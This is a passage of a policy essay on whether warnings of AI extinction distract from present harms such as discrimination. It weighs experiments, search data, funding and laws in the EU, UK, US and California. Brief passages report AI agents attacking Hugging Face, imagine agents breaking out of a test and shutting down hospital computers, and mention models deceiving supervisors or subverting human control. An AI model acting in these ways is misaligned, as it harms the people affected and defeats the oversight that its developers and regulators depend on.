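Talk of catastrophe could draw attention from present harms in a way that a survey of readers would not detect. Suppose all of a newspaper's readers respond as the participants did, and worry about biased hiring software just as much after reading about extinction as before. The extinction story still gets twice as many clicks, so the editor moves her only technology reporter onto superintelligence. Nobody is then investigating hiring software, and the next scandal takes a year longer to come out.

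The experiments leave out both parts of the mechanism that Richards and his colleagues proposed. Participants answered alone, so they couldn't take cues from one another. The headlines also didn't compete for space, as a story about extinction does on a real front page. Participants could rate both kinds of danger highly, whereas an editor, a foundation or a parliamentary committee has limited space, money or time to divide between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the outcomes and offered some a petition to sign, but their published test of distraction uses only the separate ratings.

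Five headlines are also limited exposure. By February 2024, participants had already seen nearly a year of publicity about the pause letter and the one-sentence statement, so any distraction may already have affected the control group too. But the headlines still raised participants' estimate of AI's capacity for catastrophe, so they could still be influenced.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the evidence similarly. The experiments suggest that talk of catastrophe does not distract individuals from present harms, but they do not show how it affects political agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' time. The review also reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review suggests that describing AI as if it were a person may contribute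 to this gap, because a scheming machine is easier to picture than a biased dataset, but nobody has yet tested this.

No one appears to have repeated the Zurich experiments since, or to have run a similar one on editors or officials.

### Searches and followers

What people search for is a closer measure of their attention than what they say worries them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* relies partly on an analysis of Google searches from January 2022 onwards, which compared the months before and after existential risk became big news in the spring of 2023. The analysis expressed changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much interest in a topic normally fluctuates. It also used a statistical model to estimate how much interest in existential risk affected interest in each topic, allowing for interest in AI generally.

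| Search topic | Change after spring 2023 | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 (−0.03 to +0.39) |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) |
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 (+0.06 to +0.49) |
| Emily Bender | −0.1 | +0.4 (+0.20 to +0.59) |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.1 | +0.2 (−0.04 to +0.37) |

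Interest in most of these topics rose. Searches for copyright rose, but the model's negative estimate implies that they would have risen more without the interest in existential risk. If that is right, interest in existential risk did distract people from copyright. The estimate for AI ethics is also negative, but much smaller.

I wouldn't rely heavily on any of these estimates. The model assumes that, apart from interest in AI generally, nothing affects both interest in existential risk and interest in the other topic. If artists sued an AI company in a week with few stories about extinction, the model would wrongly attribute the rise in copyright searches to the lack of extinction stories. People also search for "copyright" because of songs and films unrelated to AI. The model also implies that interest in existential risk slightly reduced interest in Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety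 researcher. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that effects of 0.1 may be noise.

The positive estimates need the same caution. People probably searched for Bender in those weeks partly because she was a prominent critic of the pause letter, so some of their attention must have gone to the quarrel rather than to the harms she wanted people to discuss.

Prominent critics of present-day harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump. This is some evidence that talk of extinction didn't silence them. But interest in AI was growing so quickly that almost anyone who wrote about it would have gained followers, and the critics might have gained more if newspapers hadn't been writing about extinction.

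### Which warnings move the public

Talk of extinction may also not be compelling enough to take much of the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition.

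Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who were relatively receptive to it, it ranked fourth of six.

This method forces people to choose between messages, so one can gain only if another loses. It measures which warnings would win if they competed for attention, but it can't show whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about jobs. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and in the mental health group a single badly received message lowered the result for the whole theme. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on campaigns, and are worried about existential risk themselves. If anything, this makes the result more believable,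 because they were reporting that their own concern persuades people least. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, and hope that the resulting laws will also help against catastrophe.

Their search data suggest the same thing. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the one-sentence statement came out in May 2023 but stayed very low compared with searches about suicides linked to chatbots. In August 2025, news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, led to a large rise in searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI regulation" and "AI extinction" rose at about the same time. One episode proves little, and the researchers admit that search data are volatile. But this one looks more like attention to a present-day harm spreading to other AI dangers than like a fixed amount of attention being divided among them.

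The same project surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that they ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Campaigners against biased software may therefore be losing more public attention to wars than to talk of superintelligence.

All of these public data predate the summer of 2026, when agents attacked Hugging Face and warnings of extinction became far more prominent. Months of alarming news might increase or reduce attention to present harms in ways that five headlines did not.

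Experts, at least, still worried about present-day harms as well as catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts who each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025–2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality had 21.6% each. Both catastrophic and present-day risks rank near the top, but without an earlier survey for comparison, these results can't show whether concern about catastrophe had been growing relative to concern about present-day harms.

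At least one prominent critic, Narayanan, has changed his mind about the distraction argument. He co-wrote a reply to the extinction statement in May 2023, but later welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's paper and said he had realized more than a year earlier that he had been wrong. The paper tested only whether individuals are distracted, and he treated the distraction of the advocacy coalitions that influence policy as a separate worry. He thought events had not borne out that worry either, because campaigners for AI ethics and for AI safety had often benefited from each other's efforts while mostly refusing to work together.

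## Where the two concerns meet and collide in money and law

Narayanan's impression is that campaigners for AI ethics and AI safety have often helped each other. This is easier to check in laws and budgets than in opinion polls. Whether the campaigners help each other depends largely on what they ask for, because some measures reduce both present-day harms and catastrophic risk, others reduce only one, and a few reduce one by making the other worse.

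### Measures that serve both concerns

Incident reporting probably comes closest to serving both concerns equally. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the authorities. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that these incidents include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Suppose a benefits office builds its fraud checks on such a model and unlawfully flags 3,000 innocent families because of their nationality. In the same month, agents running on the model break out of a test and shut down a hospital's computers. The company that made the model has to report both incidents to the same authority under the same rule. But it may never hear about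 the families, because they will complain to the benefits office.

Audits for present harms and audits for future catastrophe both need a legal right to examine the company's systems and an auditor the company doesn't control, but they share hardly any tests. An auditor of hiring software compares how often it selects people from different groups, which takes little more than the hiring records. If it picks 30% of the men and 18% of the women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. To find out whether a model would deceive its supervisors, an auditor would have to watch it carry out long tasks and perhaps inspect its internal activity.

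A law on audits can therefore cover both concerns in name but only one in practice. One draft of the EU's code of practice on how companies can comply with the AI Act required outside assessors to examine only the risks that the company itself had identified. CDT objected that nothing obliged the assessors to consider risks the company had left out. Under that draft, assessors would not have had to look for discrimination if the company had not listed it.

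Liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause, works much better against ordinary harms than against catastrophes. Suppose a company's software has a 40% chance of doing $50 million of damage to wrongly accused customers, and a $10 million repair would cut that chance to 10%. The repair would save the company $15 million in expected damages, which is more than it costs. Now suppose a $200 million safety programme would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.05%. The programme would save the world $5 billion in expectation. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the programme would save the company only $50 million, a quarter of what it costs. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap only up to the amount insurers could pay, and no one could make a claim after human extinction.

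### Measures that serve one concern or set the two against each other

Retraining a hospital algorithm to predict illness instead of cost helps patients but does nothing about loss of control, and testing whether a chatbot could help somebody make a pathogen doesn't help those patients. If each job costs $1 million and a regulator has only $1 million, it has to choose, but another $1 million would let it do both. More money would not settle the conflicts over open models, licences and monitoring, where the remedy for one problem makes the other worse.

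A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anybody can download and modify a model with open weights. A university team that wants to know why a model rates job applicants with foreign names lower can learn much more if it has the weights. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says that rigorous academic experiments often depend on access to weights and training data. But a criminal can download the same file and strip out the safeguards. Bengio adds that a developer cannot fix weaknesses that people discover in an open model after its release.

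In 2024 he thought open models might still be doing more good than harm. For more dangerous models, he proposed giving trustworthy researchers access under conditions that stop them from taking the code away. He also accepted that keeping models closed leaves immense power with the few organisations able to train them, and wanted the law to force those organisations to share control with outsiders. This compromise would preserve much of the research on bias. Somebody would still have to decide which researchers are trustworthy, and a company with that power might exclude those most likely to embarrass it.

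Licensing has a similar side effect. If a licence to train AI costs $5 million a year in tests and lawyers, a company with revenue of $20 billion will hardly notice, while a start-up with $10 million will lose half its revenue. A rule meant to prevent catastrophe could then concentrate power in a few companies, which the DAIR statement listed among the harms already under way. Regulators can reduce this risk by exempting small models. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few companies will fall under its strictest rules and calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply. Such an exemption works as long as dangerous models remain expensive to train.

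Monitoring can also lead to wrongful accusations, the harm that began this dispute. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them want to make a biological weapon. A program that reads every conversation, catches 99% of the would-be attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will report 99 guilty people and about 100,000 innocent ones. If the police treat each report as the Dutch tax office treated its risk profiles, the program might prevent an atrocity but will create a new scandal. A privacy law that made companies delete conversations after a day would have the opposite fault, because investigators could no longer trace an attack.

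### Brauner and Chan's four proposals

Brauner and Chan based their hope of cooperation on four proposals that they thought would address the causes shared by both problems. The first proposal combines two different kinds of oversight, so the table lists them separately.

| Proposal | Effect on present-day harms | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public oversight of computing power | Slight, since harmful systems can be small | Potentially large |
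| Public oversight of data | Potentially large | Uncertain |
| Independent audits | Large if auditors test for bias | Large if auditors test for loss of control |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | Depends on the people and the rules | Depends on whether people can follow what the AI does |
| More money for safety, transparency and social impacts | Depends on the division of the money | Depends on the division of the money |

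Brauner and Chan suggest that governments monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and why. This would help a government notice a company training an unusually powerful model. It would not have helped the Dutch parents, because a risk profile for benefit claims needs very little computing power. Oversight of data would help more, since a regulator could ask whether records of past spending are a fair guide to who is ill.

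Brauner and Chan's best example of a policy that serves both concerns is auditing, which has already exposed bias in facial recognition and which they hope could also catch systems that subvert human control. Human oversight could serve both too, but involving people isn't enough. Dutch officials were already enforcing the repayments, and their involvement didn't protect the people affected. Brauner and Chan ask for *meaningful* oversight, which presumably requires officials with the time and authority to overrule the software. If AI becomes much more capable than its supervisors, even conscientious ones may not understand what they are approving.

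Brauner and Chan want companies to spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe and studying its social effects. They also want much more public money for researchers outside industry. Both camps could campaign for this proposal together, but they would compete again for shares of the public money once a ministry announced its budget.

So only audits clearly serve both concerns, and only if the law requires auditors to look for both problems. The other proposals allow plenty of cooperation, but less than a shared list suggests.

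### Washington and Bletchley in 2023

Alarm about extinction does not seem to have pushed present-day harms off the political agenda. They were still on it in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the open letters, when the effect should have appeared. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. It also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes.

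In their paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp see a fellowship as a channel of influence in the Senate. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety with roots in effective altruism, paid for the fellowship, which placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the chamber's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the funder had access to an important office, but it does not show that Heinrich neglected anything as a result.

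The British summit at Bletchley Park in November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had explained beforehand that they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes and governments do address these harms.

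Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order after returning to office in 2025, because his government considered it the start of an onerous regulatory regime. The protections against bias and the reporting of safety tests ended together, so the repeal set back both concerns rather than favoring one over the other.

### How discrimination slipped down the European list

The EU's voluntary code of practice is the best evidence of a present-day harm being dropped while catastrophic risks were kept. Its safety chapter covers models with *systemic risk*, which the AI Act defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

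The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from November 2024, named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The second draft had one list of risks that companies had to treat as systemic and another that they only had to consider. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, report criticism that this made large-scale discrimination optional. They seem to have the wrong draft, because the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) put "large-scale, illegal discrimination" on the compulsory list and gave the example of a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many other products. Privacy and surveillance were on the optional list.

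The drafters moved discrimination to the optional list in the third draft, published in March 2025. CDT quotes their explanation that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, were better suited to these risks. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters also reasoned that the companies that build products on general-purpose models should be responsible, because the models have many uses their developers don't know about.

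CDT replied that those other laws leave gaps. The law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A small company that builds hiring software on somebody else's model can't retrain the model to remove its bias, and may not know what data it was trained on. CDT also rejected the idea that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but could be more prejudiced against its speakers.

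In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the draft departed from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which recognises risks to fundamental rights. Bengio led that report and was also one of the chairs who drafted the code, although he headed the group on technical safeguards, not the one on risk assessment.

The final code, published in July 2025, partly reversed this change. ALLAI (2025) notes that companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they compile their list of possible systemic risks. But Gilbert + Tobin list only four risks that the code itself identifies as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. Torchio and Goodger welcome the end of the two-tier list, although its end is hard to reconcile with the code identifying those four risks. They ask the EU to add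 discrimination by name at the next revision.

Concern about catastrophe probably helped push discrimination out of the code. A code that starts from what only the most advanced models can do will naturally give more weight to loss of control than to bias, which much simpler systems also produce. The AI Act's definition pointed the drafters in that direction before they started writing.

Industry pressure explains other changes better. Torchio and Goodger report that companies strongly opposed strict rules on both copyright and risk, that they had privileged access to meetings, and that American officials also tried to influence the text. Between the third draft and the final code, the drafters removed protection for whistleblowers, who might report either dangerous or biased models. They also let companies wait until a model's release to deliver full safety reports, which may be too late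 to prevent harm. The safety camp would be unlikely to have given these up if it had been winning at the expense of human rights groups. IAPP reports that several members of the European Parliament also accused the Commission of allowing last-minute removals that weakened both transparency and risk assessment.

### The British institute that dropped bias

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute at the end of the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The government also mentioned tools for analysing training data for bias.

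In February 2025 a new government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament as technology secretary, Kyle (2025) said the new name better described the priorities the team had always had. A spokesperson for his department told UKTN (2025) that bias had never been a priority. Bias may never have been near the top of the institute's priorities, but in 2023 the government had told the public it was among them.

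Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with these harms (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) answered that his department was dealing with them through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance.

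The institute dropped one present-day harm to concentrate on graver dangers, which looks like what the distraction claim describes, but it still worked on others. It gained a new team on criminal misuse, and its priorities included fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, both of which already have victims. The government was separating crime and national security from fairness, which it assigned elsewhere. Its announcement also promised economic growth and a partnership with Anthropic.

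Kyle did mention that AI models themselves might be dangerous, not only the people who misuse them. Worry about loss of control therefore helped to justify the institute's narrower purpose. It doesn't explain why the government chose freedom of speech and bias as the two subjects to disown in public. Politicians were arguing about both for reasons that had little to do with extinction.

### The American action plan

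In its July 2025 AI action plan, the Trump administration told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to revise its guidance on managing AI risks and remove all references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Companies use this guidance voluntarily, so the change did not repeal any ban on discrimination, but it withdrew official advice on two of the best-known present-day harms.

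The administration gave political reasons. The plan called for AI to reflect truth instead of "social engineering agendas", and an accompanying order, "Preventing woke AI in the federal government", told agencies to buy only ideologically neutral systems, according to Tech Policy Press. FedScoop reported that a senior official called DEI the "main" target of that effort. None of the stated reasons was that guidance on misinformation was taking time from preventing extinction.

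The same plan supported several things that people worried about catastrophe want, including research into how AI models work and how to control them. The reason it gave was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. But it also encouraged open weights, told officials to review earlier Federal Trade Commission investigations, and proposed withholding some federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. Those policies could weaken protection against both kinds of danger.

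AI safety research probably survived in Washington because officials could describe it as national security, while work on discrimination had become a partisan issue. The deletions and the research on control therefore don't show that AI safety beat AI ethics. Safety campaigners may still be tempted to stay quiet about bias to keep their funding. If they do, critics could fairly complain about their conduct, even though warnings of extinction did not cause the cuts.

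### Grants for the two kinds of work

Three pairs of grants suggest that funders did not move their money to AI safety after the spring of 2023. If they had, organisations working on present-day harms should have struggled to renew their grants. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are two of the main American funders of AI ethics, and AI for the People campaigns against racial bias in technology.

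| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Per year | Grant in 2023 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $0.11 million | $1.33 million over 3 years | $0.44 million |
| Ford, DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years | $0.33 million | $1.10 million over 2 years | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years | $0.10 million | $0.35 million over 2 years | $0.18 million |

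Each recipient got more per year the second time, and Ford made both its 2023 grants in August, after the statement on extinction. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present-day harms, without saying over how many years.

These figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely, but they can't rule out a slower loss, because foundations often take many months to decide on a grant. Interest in all AI issues was also growing, so the three groups might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

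Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy alone has directed $336 million to AI safety research over an unstated period. The $200 million is what ten funders promised to spend, so comparing the two does not show that safety gets more. Neither figure includes the budgets of AI companies or governments, and both are too old to describe 2026. A fair comparison would need totals that cover the same years and classify borderline work, such as research on how to inspect a model, in the same way.

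The gap in government spending is wider in at least one case. Britain offered up to £400,000 when it opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge in 2023. The taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute started that year with £100 million, and Torchio and Goodger put the institute's staff at 250. The challenge is only part of British spending on discrimination by AI, but Kyle named it when he assured Parliament that others were dealing with the problem, and its budget is very small for that job.

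Money given to AI safety might not otherwise have gone to work on bias. A donor who gives to AI safety because she fears extinction might have funded work on pandemics instead, just as a household that buys solar panels wasn't choosing between them and a flood barrier. The two concerns are more likely to compete where the same specialists could work on either. For example, Loi and colleagues argue that when existential risk takes up much of the funding for research on aligning AI with human intentions, researchers may neglect a more immediate problem, such as AI that manipulates its users emotionally.

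### Whether talk of extinction serves large companies

Some critics think the extinction debate mainly benefits the companies that build AI. Lazar and colleagues noted that industry leaders who signed the one-sentence statement were also best placed to gain wealth and power from AI, and that the regulations they proposed would "further cement their power". The licensing example shows how this could happen, since a rule that costs every developer the same amount protects the largest ones from competition.

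Loi and colleagues add that warnings about superintelligence cost companies nothing in the near term. Profits are safe if AI stays under control, and will no longer matter if it doesn't. Companies can also point to their safety research to look responsible without answering for the harm their products do today.

Brauner and Chan replied that most signatories of the statement, including themselves, were academics who didn't work for industry. This is a good answer to the accusation that the statement was a marketing ploy, but it doesn't fully answer Lazar and colleagues, because a licensing law would protect large companies just as well if sincere professors had proposed it.

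The companies' behaviour gives the objection mixed support. If they wanted regulation to shut out rivals, they should have welcomed laws on catastrophic risk, but in 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed a Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. The governor vetoed it. Companies also fought the risk rules in the European code, and one of the largest refused to sign it. Loi and colleagues overlook that warnings about superintelligence can evidently threaten profits once legislators turn them into legal duties.

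A company might still like the warnings and dislike the duties. Talk of extinction makes its products sound powerful, and voluntary promises let it look careful while giving up little. The best protection is to judge each proposal by what it would require of the largest companies. They would gain little from a duty to admit independent auditors, backed by a power to stop a release. Both camps should be suspicious of a licence that the largest companies can easily afford and their competitors can't.

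### Shared opponents

Bengio draws the opposite lesson from the industry's power: everyone who wants regulation "with effective teeth" should unite. In his view, people worried about present-day harms and people worried about catastrophe both want governments to protect the public through regulation and public oversight. They also face the same opponents, who often have a financial interest in developing AI as fast as possible and have already weakened or blocked legislation in many countries. He regrets that infighting makes success less likely.

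Having the same opponents is enough to put the two camps on the same side when both want to stop something. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed banning states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Campaigners for children's safety, civil rights groups, unions and people worried about catastrophe all objected, as did many state officials from both parties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. These groups didn't need to agree on what a good AI law would contain, because each had or wanted a state law that the ban would have blocked.

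Writing a new law together is harder, because a researcher who depends on open weights to study discrimination and a biologist who fears engineered pathogens may distrust the same company and still want opposite rules. Their best chance is to agree on measures such as audits and incident reporting, and to let each other pursue the rest separately. Torchio and Goodger's proposals for the European code are a modest example. The proposals would add discrimination to the list of systemic risks, require earlier reports on dangerous models and restore whistleblower protection. Torchio and Goodger thank experts from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, for contributing.

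California has passed a separate law for each concern. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. Two weeks later he signed another that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Passing the first law evidently didn't keep the legislature from passing the second. But he also vetoed a bill on software that disciplines or dismisses workers, which was a defeat for people worried about present-day harms. His stated reason was that the bill put unfocused requirements on businesses, not that another danger was more urgent.

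Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. This law covers only bias, while California's law on large AI developers covers only catastrophe. Together, such laws protect people from more dangers than either would alone, but no single inspector sees both kinds of evidence.

A government can also try to divide the coalition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. The order exempted state laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI from the proposed override, but not laws on catastrophic risk or most laws against biased software in private companies. Parents' groups could accept those terms and leave the coalition, which would give campaigners against discrimination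 and campaigners against extinction fewer allies and more reason to work together.
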